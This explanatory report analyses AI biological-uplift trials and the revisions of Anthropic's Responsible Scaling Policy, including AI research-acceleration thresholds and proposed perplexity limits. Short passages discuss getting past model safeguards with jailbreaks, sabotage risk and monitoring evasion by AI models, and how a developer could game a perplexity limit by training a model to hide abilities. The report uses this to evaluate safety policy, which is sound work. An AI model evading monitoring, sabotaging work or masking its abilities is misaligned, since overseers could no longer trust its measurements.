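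After seeing how few people had completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Another exploratory analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

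### Two headlines from one trial

A journalist could use the paper's abstract to report either that AI gave beginners no detectable help with the full job or that it made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the two statements don't deserve equal weight.

Hong and colleagues named the primary endpoint in advance, so the first headline fairly describes the trial's main test. But there were only nine completions in total, so the result is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

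The cell culture result was one of four registered secondary outcomes, and the team did not adjust for testing four outcomes. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be statistically significant about 19% of the time. The more striking result in the table also excludes the 25 people who stopped attending or missed too many sessions, and those who persisted with AI may have differed from those who persisted without it.

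The second headline claim has the weakest support. The team chose the pooled analysis behind it after seeing the results, and the interval from that analysis is consistent with no effect.

Hong and colleagues also changed parts of their plan. They replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to small counts, and lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because of limits on the materials given to participants. They registered their full analysis plan only after the trial had started. But they made all these decisions before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have used them to favour either arm.

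### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small because its planners were too optimistic. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. If those rates had been correct, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of finding a significant difference (90% power). Experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

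Suppose a new team expects 5% of people to succeed without AI and wants to detect a rise to 15%. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or 137 people per group. A more exact version gives about 140 per group, so the trial would need 280 people in total, nearly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had.

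With ten people per arm, a one-sided test would detect a rise from 5% to 15% only about 3% of the time. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one almost every time by running a trial this small.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which ten people used an early version of the Beam model and ten used another model, Kimi K3, to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report acknowledges that the sample was small but concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The data can't support that conclusion, because even with only one of ten Beam users scoring above zero, the share in a larger population could plausibly be as high as 45%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure the uplift from either.

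To show that uplift is small, a developer would need the kind of equivalence test that Gringras used for benchmarks. If a developer had decided that only a tripling of the completion rate would matter, the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 would have ruled out a rise that large, but the trial would have been inconclusive if the threshold had been a doubling. Ruling out a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 235 people per arm, even if the model had no effect.

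*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that power calculations and hypothesis tests don't suit uplift studies. A small pilot is useful for watching how beginners go wrong and which advice they misread. But a developer who uses one to justify weaker safeguards is making a claim about the size of an effect, and needs enough participants to support it.

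### The trial behind a release decision

Few developers had published uplift trials for their current models by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and credits only Anthropic with such a trial. The Frontier Model Forum, however, lists earlier controlled studies by Meta and OpenAI.

Anthropic reported its trial in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

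| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis of the threat had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections in its safety policy, so it applied them as a precaution. It decided that its existing protections were enough for Sonnet 4.

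Both decisions look reasonable given the size of the groups. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8, while the interval for Sonnet 4's runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which is entirely below it. A company that compared only the point estimates with 2.8 would have cleared both models.

The upper level, a ratio of 5, was less sensible because no model could have reached it in this trial. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the difference between the two scores, which couldn't exceed 0.75. A ratio is a poor threshold unless the developer knows roughly how the comparison group will score. The system card, Anthropic's report on the models, lists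 the levels beside the results without giving the date the company set them.

The trial was one of several inputs. Deloitte's experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and the model scored 0.83 on one automated virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as pointing to ASL-3. However, every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic also noted that written plans are a much weaker guide to real danger than practical work, but kept a similar threshold as a precaution. Perrigo reported the release under the headline *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which leaves out much of these qualifications. It could suggest that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, when Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule this out.

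### What changed in 2026

Newer evidence makes the laboratory trial less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. This suggests that knowledge is no longer the main obstacle for many beginners. It is consistent with the laboratory result, because answering questions and doing practical work are different skills.

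Bad advice may also explain part of the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI arm's conversations and notebooks for one task. They found that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 41% of them succeeded. The original coding had suggested that 56 people planned the task correctly and only 12 of them succeeded, about half that rate, which made manual skill look like the main barrier.

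The 29 participants may already have been better at laboratory work, so better advice might not raise everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect future trials could find more uplift.

The largest of the newer trials came from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Before collecting data, the team defined material uplift as an improvement that was statistically significant and at least 10% of a measure's range. The improvement also had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when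 they used it to revise their own. The model, which had not been released, met this test for radiological weapons but not for biological ones.

No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement from revision could be due to extra time. Amazon's rule also puts the burden of proof on showing uplift, whereas Anthropic's puts it on ruling uplift out. A small or noisy trial would therefore lead Amazon to find no uplift, but would lead Anthropic to strengthen its protections. Anthropic's approach is safer for a rare and catastrophic harm, though it will sometimes place unnecessary protections on a harmless model.

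By July 2026, Anthropic was treating its new model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and released it with ASL-3 protections. Because the company already assumes this danger exists, another trial of the unprotected model would change few decisions. It would learn more from testing whether its protections work.

### Changing models, unskilled users and leaks between arms

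Trials of AI have some problems that drug trials mostly don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) offers 33 guidelines for dealing with them. Some address AI directly, while several others repeat standard advice, such as naming a single primary outcome and stating in advance how the intervention should work and how it might fail.

A model can change while a trial is running. The guidelines recommend fixing the version, but if a trial takes months, that model will be old by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result is an average over a changing set of tools and provides little evidence about either of those two models.

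People also differ in how well they use AI. The guidelines advise measuring this skill before random assignment and balancing it between the arms. In the laboratory trial, all participants took a four-hour AI course before they were assigned to an arm. Yet 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Zhang found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them. A trial with unskilled users may therefore underestimate what a more practised attacker could achieve.

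Spillover occurs when people in the comparison arm benefit from an AI model, by secretly using one or by learning from someone who has. If AI raises completion from 5% to 15%, but one in ten of the comparison group uses it anyway, that group's completion rate becomes 6%, and the trial needs about 180 people per arm instead of 140. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites and put the two arms in separate rooms. Four people in the internet arm still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

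One of the guidelines, a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, fits safety trials badly. Its purpose is to limit early false positives, which could mislead a young field. At that level, the trial designed to detect a rise from 5% to 15% would need about 240 people per arm, and with only 140 it would miss real uplift more often. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect is usually worse than a false positive. The document also suggests equivalence tests for small or absent effects, which would be more useful to a developer here. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

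### Randomising the safeguard

These trials were designed to measure the hazard posed by AI models without safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, and Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards. The size of the uplift therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

Amazon came closer to testing a safeguard. After finding the radiological uplift, it added adversarial training and updated its content moderation, then retested the model against the same criteria. Gupta and colleagues report that the protected model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a useful before-and-after comparison with a criterion fixed in advance, but Amazon did not randomly assign people to the protected and unprotected versions. Also, a model fails under Amazon's rule only if there is proof of uplift, so a smaller or noisier retest would have been easier to pass.

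A direct test would randomly assign people to three arms, one with only the internet, one with an unprotected model and one with the same model behind its safeguards. They would work on a harmless task that the developer had set the safeguards to block as if it were dangerous. The share of uplift that the safeguards remove would be:

share removed = (unprotected − protected) ÷ (unprotected − internet only)

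If 5% of the internet arm, 15% of the unprotected arm and 7% of the protected arm completed the task, the safeguards would have removed 8 of the 10 percentage points of uplift, or 80%. The developer could set a success criterion of removing at least 70% of the uplift, with a limit on how many ordinary requests the safeguards may refuse. The developer would need the unprotected arm even if it had already measured the hazard. If that arm did no better than the internet arm, there would be no uplift to remove, and a low completion rate in the protected arm would not show that the safeguards worked.

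Detecting the difference between 15% and 7% would take about 240 people in each of three arms, or 720 in all, and estimating the share removed precisely would take more. A trial of that size is expensive for laboratory work but feasible for tasks on a computer. In education, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 students. It also cites research suggesting that safeguards built into a tutor may reduce the harm that general-purpose AI does to students' independent work.

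No published trial appears to have randomised a biological safeguard in this way. One particular difficulty is that most beginners would probably give up after a few refusals, while a determined attacker would look for a jailbreak or switch to a less protected model. A trial could pay participants for getting past the safeguards, as Anthropic's bounties did, and give some of them a known jailbreak. It could also let everyone switch to freely available models, which would show how much one company's safeguards achieve when other companies don't have them.

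## Anthropic's capability thresholds and dated safety goals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. The policy described abilities that the models did not yet have and committed the company to stronger safeguards once they did. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, which makes it a good case for studying what happens to criteria as models get closer to meeting them.

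### The 2023 design

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and later applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

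A capability threshold determines when a company must act, but not whether acting makes anyone safer. Anthropic (2026) addressed this second question in the policy's theory of change, which it set out when announcing version 3.0. It expected its staff to work faster on safeguards if a launch depended on them, and other developers to adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped governments would be helping by the time models reached the highest capability levels, where one company probably couldn't provide enough protection alone.

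The announcement gives no measure or date for any of these effects. In 2023, Anthropic could have predicted, for example, that at least three other leading developers would adopt a pause commitment by the end of 2024.

### Nine versions in three years

The dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
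|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research and dropped tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
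| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the research threshold again |

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its own rules in the year before version 2.0. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it did not design the tests in one domain to provide the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had made teams rush and that nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders would probably never have discovered the three-day delay on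 their own, but in both cases Anthropic responded to the shortfall by relaxing the rule.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own theory

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that the policy had put useful pressure on its staff and its competitors. Its engineers developed better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Governments, including California's, had begun to require such frameworks.

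This is weak evidence of an effect, because the company had no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks anyway, and Anthropic had other reasons to stop its product from helping people make weapons. A published framework is also an output rather than a safety outcome, and the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers suggests that a developer may not always follow its own framework.

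The thresholds created less agreement about risk than Anthropic had hoped. The company found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it had a weak case for asking others to do the same because it was uncertain about the risk itself.

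Part of the ambiguity came from the policy's wording, which still describes one threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training without defining "significantly". Version 2.0 had also removed the requirement to fix tests in advance, because such tests might miss new dangers or trigger alarms too early. Keeping the requirement would not necessarily have resolved the ambiguity, since a model can pass a fixed test without being dangerous. A threshold would have been clearer if Anthropic had specified both the test and what it would do about a borderline result.

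Anthropic also didn't get the government help it had hoped for. It wrote that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest standard of security for a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

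### What replaced the pause commitment

In Version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company says it can't commit to following them alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

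The policy replaces the old commitment with a requirement for a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

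The policy requires an external review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and must be free to publish criticism as long as it protects confidential information. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. That check excludes "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could get a perfect result for publishing reports on time even if its safeguards had got worse.

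### Setting and grading a roadmap goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. The company describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress towards them. It must announce whether it has met them, set new goals when it succeeds, and discuss any changes or missed goals in a Risk Report. It keeps the old roadmaps online. Anthropic can change a goal, but it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering one just because it can't reach it.

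One of Anthropic's first goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways of protecting its models and other secrets. On April 2, 2026, 37 days after announcing version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it had launched the projects. It replaced the goal with more detailed goals for the research itself.

Meeting the goal of launching these projects showed that people had started work, not that Anthropic's models had become harder to steal. The projects were probably well advanced when the company published the goal, so the roadmap may have had little to do with their launch. The red-teaming goal was more demanding because it set a comparison that Anthropic could have lost. A similar security goal might be that, by a set date, an outside team given six months and an ordinary employee's access has failed to copy a decoy file stored like a model's weights.

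### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research shows how much a criterion's wording can matter. If AI systems start doing most of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, their abilities could grow faster than people can test them or add safeguards.

After version 2.1 split the threshold, the lower level covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

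Version 3.0 came out two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, although a separate one covers AI systems that are in a position to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

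Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A company progressing twice as fast would therefore achieve a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

This is harder than doubling the speed of research on algorithms. If AI did that, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year. Computing power would still grow threefold, so the combined gain would be 27. That equals 9^1.5, so overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, Anthropic would need algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which means research on them would have to go three times as fast.

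Anthropic revised this part of the policy twice in 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if discoveries became so difficult that progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, the threshold wouldn't be met even though AI was doubling the rate of progress.

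Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady pace may continue. That is a reasonable way to decide when an emergency has begun, but half of the progress in this example depends on AI. If the other obstacles became easier to overcome, progress could speed up suddenly, without any warning from the threshold.

### An estimate close to the limit

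The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put AI's speedup of the company's research at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which was more likely to be too high than too low, but included the caveat that a true figure above 2 was plausible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

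METR also studied research at Anthropic more broadly in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty.

An estimate of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. If Anthropic must act unless it can rule out a doubling, this estimate requires it to act, but if it must act only once a doubling is proven, it can wait. The policy requires only that AI's role in a doubling be "plausible", and sets no standard of evidence for the doubling itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed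 the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate for a company worried about the pace of AI, but readers still have to take the conclusions on trust.

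### The determination in November

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing with the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | A warning that Anthropic might not notice an acceleration until after it had happened |
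| November 2 | First amendment | An admission that this had already occurred in the past, and a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card | An uncertain judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold |
| November 10 | Second amendment | A determination that Anthropic had met the threshold, because of the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

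The last two entries are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the amendment covers the direction of the company's research. The policy's phrase "observes or expects" allows Anthropic to act on a forecast. This is sensible because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind a new model is finished, so a company that waited for them could introduce safeguards too late.

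A forecast needs to be specific enough to check later. The amendment doesn't identify the future models, estimate how much they will speed up research, or give a date, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. The company could have written down its forecast, published a hash of the file, and let an outside evaluator compare the forecast with the results a year later.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco,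 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These descriptions differ because delaying a model's training also delays its release, but doesn't stop a company from releasing models it has already trained.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days, as a trial, before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei suggested a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, as a rule for the whole industry.

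### Did the policy require the pause?

On the public record, it did not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and the text of version 3.4 is consistent with that. It requires the company to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a model that crosses the research threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
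- **Its competitors are safer.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay as needed until its own protections for such models are at least as good.

Anthropic has not publicly claimed to be in either situation. Under the policy, the company may also pause for other reasons, as version 3.1 clarified.

Read literally, the November determination didn't make an external review compulsory. A review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one or Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not concluded this about any existing model. Meeting the threshold does trigger other plans, such as completing major security projects and keeping central records of all critical AI development, but they don't include a pause.

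The pause is therefore poor evidence that the thresholds slow development. It came twenty days after the determination, and concern about the pace of research may have led to both, but Anthropic could have announced the determination without announcing a pause. The pause also lacks a success criterion. Anthropic has said publicly that it must be satisfied with its progress before training begins, but it has not said which security test the safeguards must pass or which alignment result would be good enough.

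### A broken promise or an honest revision?

Critics see version 3.0 as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part critique on Mowshowitz's blog, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it expected in its original theory of change that one company couldn't provide the later safeguards alone. A commitment to pause was most valuable for when the company would have a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

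People may also have relied on the pause commitment. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If the commitment attracted some of them, Anthropic benefited from a promise it never had to keep.

The critics also doubt that the new policy constrains anything. The second part of the critique argues that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as one, so a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is good enough. In the discussion of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is quoted as having expected all along that the policy would prove empty. One commenter wanted to give him credit but asked for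 a link to the prediction, since a forecast is hard to credit without a dated record.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, believes that the specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. A promise that the company expects to break also gives the public false reassurance. On this view, Anthropic acted honestly by changing the policy openly, with reasons and a changelog, before its models reached the higher levels.

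Defenders can cite the November pause, when Anthropic postponed training its next model although no rule required it to. Critics can reply that the company itself decided to wait and will also decide when training starts, a discretion the 2023 commitment was supposed to limit.

The defenders are probably right that an unconditional promise was badly designed, but that doesn't excuse Anthropic for making it. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause unless a competitor was close behind, which is roughly what it wrote in 2026. Its staff and the public would then have known how much protection they were getting.

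### Telling learning from goalpost-moving

Companies should revise a criterion when they learn it was wrong, but they also have an incentive to revise one they are about to fail. To tell the difference, an outsider can ask the company to judge the same evidence under the old and new wording and publish both results. If the results agree, the company has not avoided anything by changing the rule. If only the old wording would have required action, the company should be able to name something it has learned since it set the criterion that would justify the change even to someone with no stake in the result.

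| Revision | Anthropic's reason | Result under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Longer evaluation deadline, October 2024 | The short deadline led to rushed tests | Published: three days late |
| Fewer insider threats, May 2025 | The excluded insiders added little to the relevant risks | Not in the changelog |
| No unilateral pause commitment, February 2026 | Thresholds were ambiguous, governments slow and later safeguards infeasible alone | Published for one research threshold two weeks earlier: not crossed |
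| Steady progress doesn't count, July 2026 | The old wording didn't settle this case | Not in the changelog |

The longer deadline passes this test best, because Anthropic published its failure and had learned something from a year of evaluations. The change on insider threats has a specific rationale that security experts could examine, but it took effect in the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Publishing an assessment against the old standard would have addressed the suspicion that the company couldn't meet it.

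The published result for February 2026 covers only the research threshold. This is partly because Anthropic had learned how ambiguous the thresholds were, and partly because it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, a possibility it had known about from the start.

The July revision is the hardest to judge. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported in August that it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but that its AI models had been a key factor in keeping progress at the faster rate. That is close to the case the July revision had just excluded. The old wording might have led to the same conclusion, but readers can't tell without seeing the result under each wording. Anthropic could avoid this problem by keeping the old wording in force until its next Risk Report and applying both versions there.

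### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A company would find it harder to rewrite a criterion that it shared with its competitors. On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each limit until they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. For each piece of text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. The calculation is:

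loss = −(average of ln *p*)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct piece a probability of 1/10, its loss would be about 2.3 and its perplexity would be 10. Better predictions lower both numbers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training setup or the test format.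 A limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The reply includes these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on an index where higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

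If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model, even if everyone had complied. This is a failure of construct validity, because loss measures the quality of pretraining and the limit is meant to control what the finished model can do.

Deliberate gaming would make the problem worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could be subtler. For example, if a rare symbol makes up one in every 1,000 pieces of the test text, the developer could train the model to give it a probability of e^−100. Those pieces would add 100 ÷ 1,000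 = 0.1 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 2.0 would then have a measured loss of about 2.1, and its perplexity would rise from 7.4 to 8.2, while its abilities stayed almost the same.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and try to train hidden abilities back into the model. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, since a developer could have a legitimate reason to change how it trains a model or divides up text. They also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were lifted or one company broke it.

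They still support the proposal, partly because a number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. That comparison applies to Anthropic's current policy, which relies on strong arguments instead of fixed tests. An auditor can at least recalculate a loss, but a bad argument can be hard to expose when the company that wrote it also judges it.

Using several measures would close some of the gaps. If developers had to stop when a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its capability index rose above 145, the rule would catch both GPT-4.5 and o3. A company could still train a model to do badly on the index, but it would have to disguise two results instead of one. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In an earlier proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development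 inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also suggested publishing how it divides its computing power.

Companies would also need someone to judge whether a developer has crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to do this. Each developer currently measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test text.
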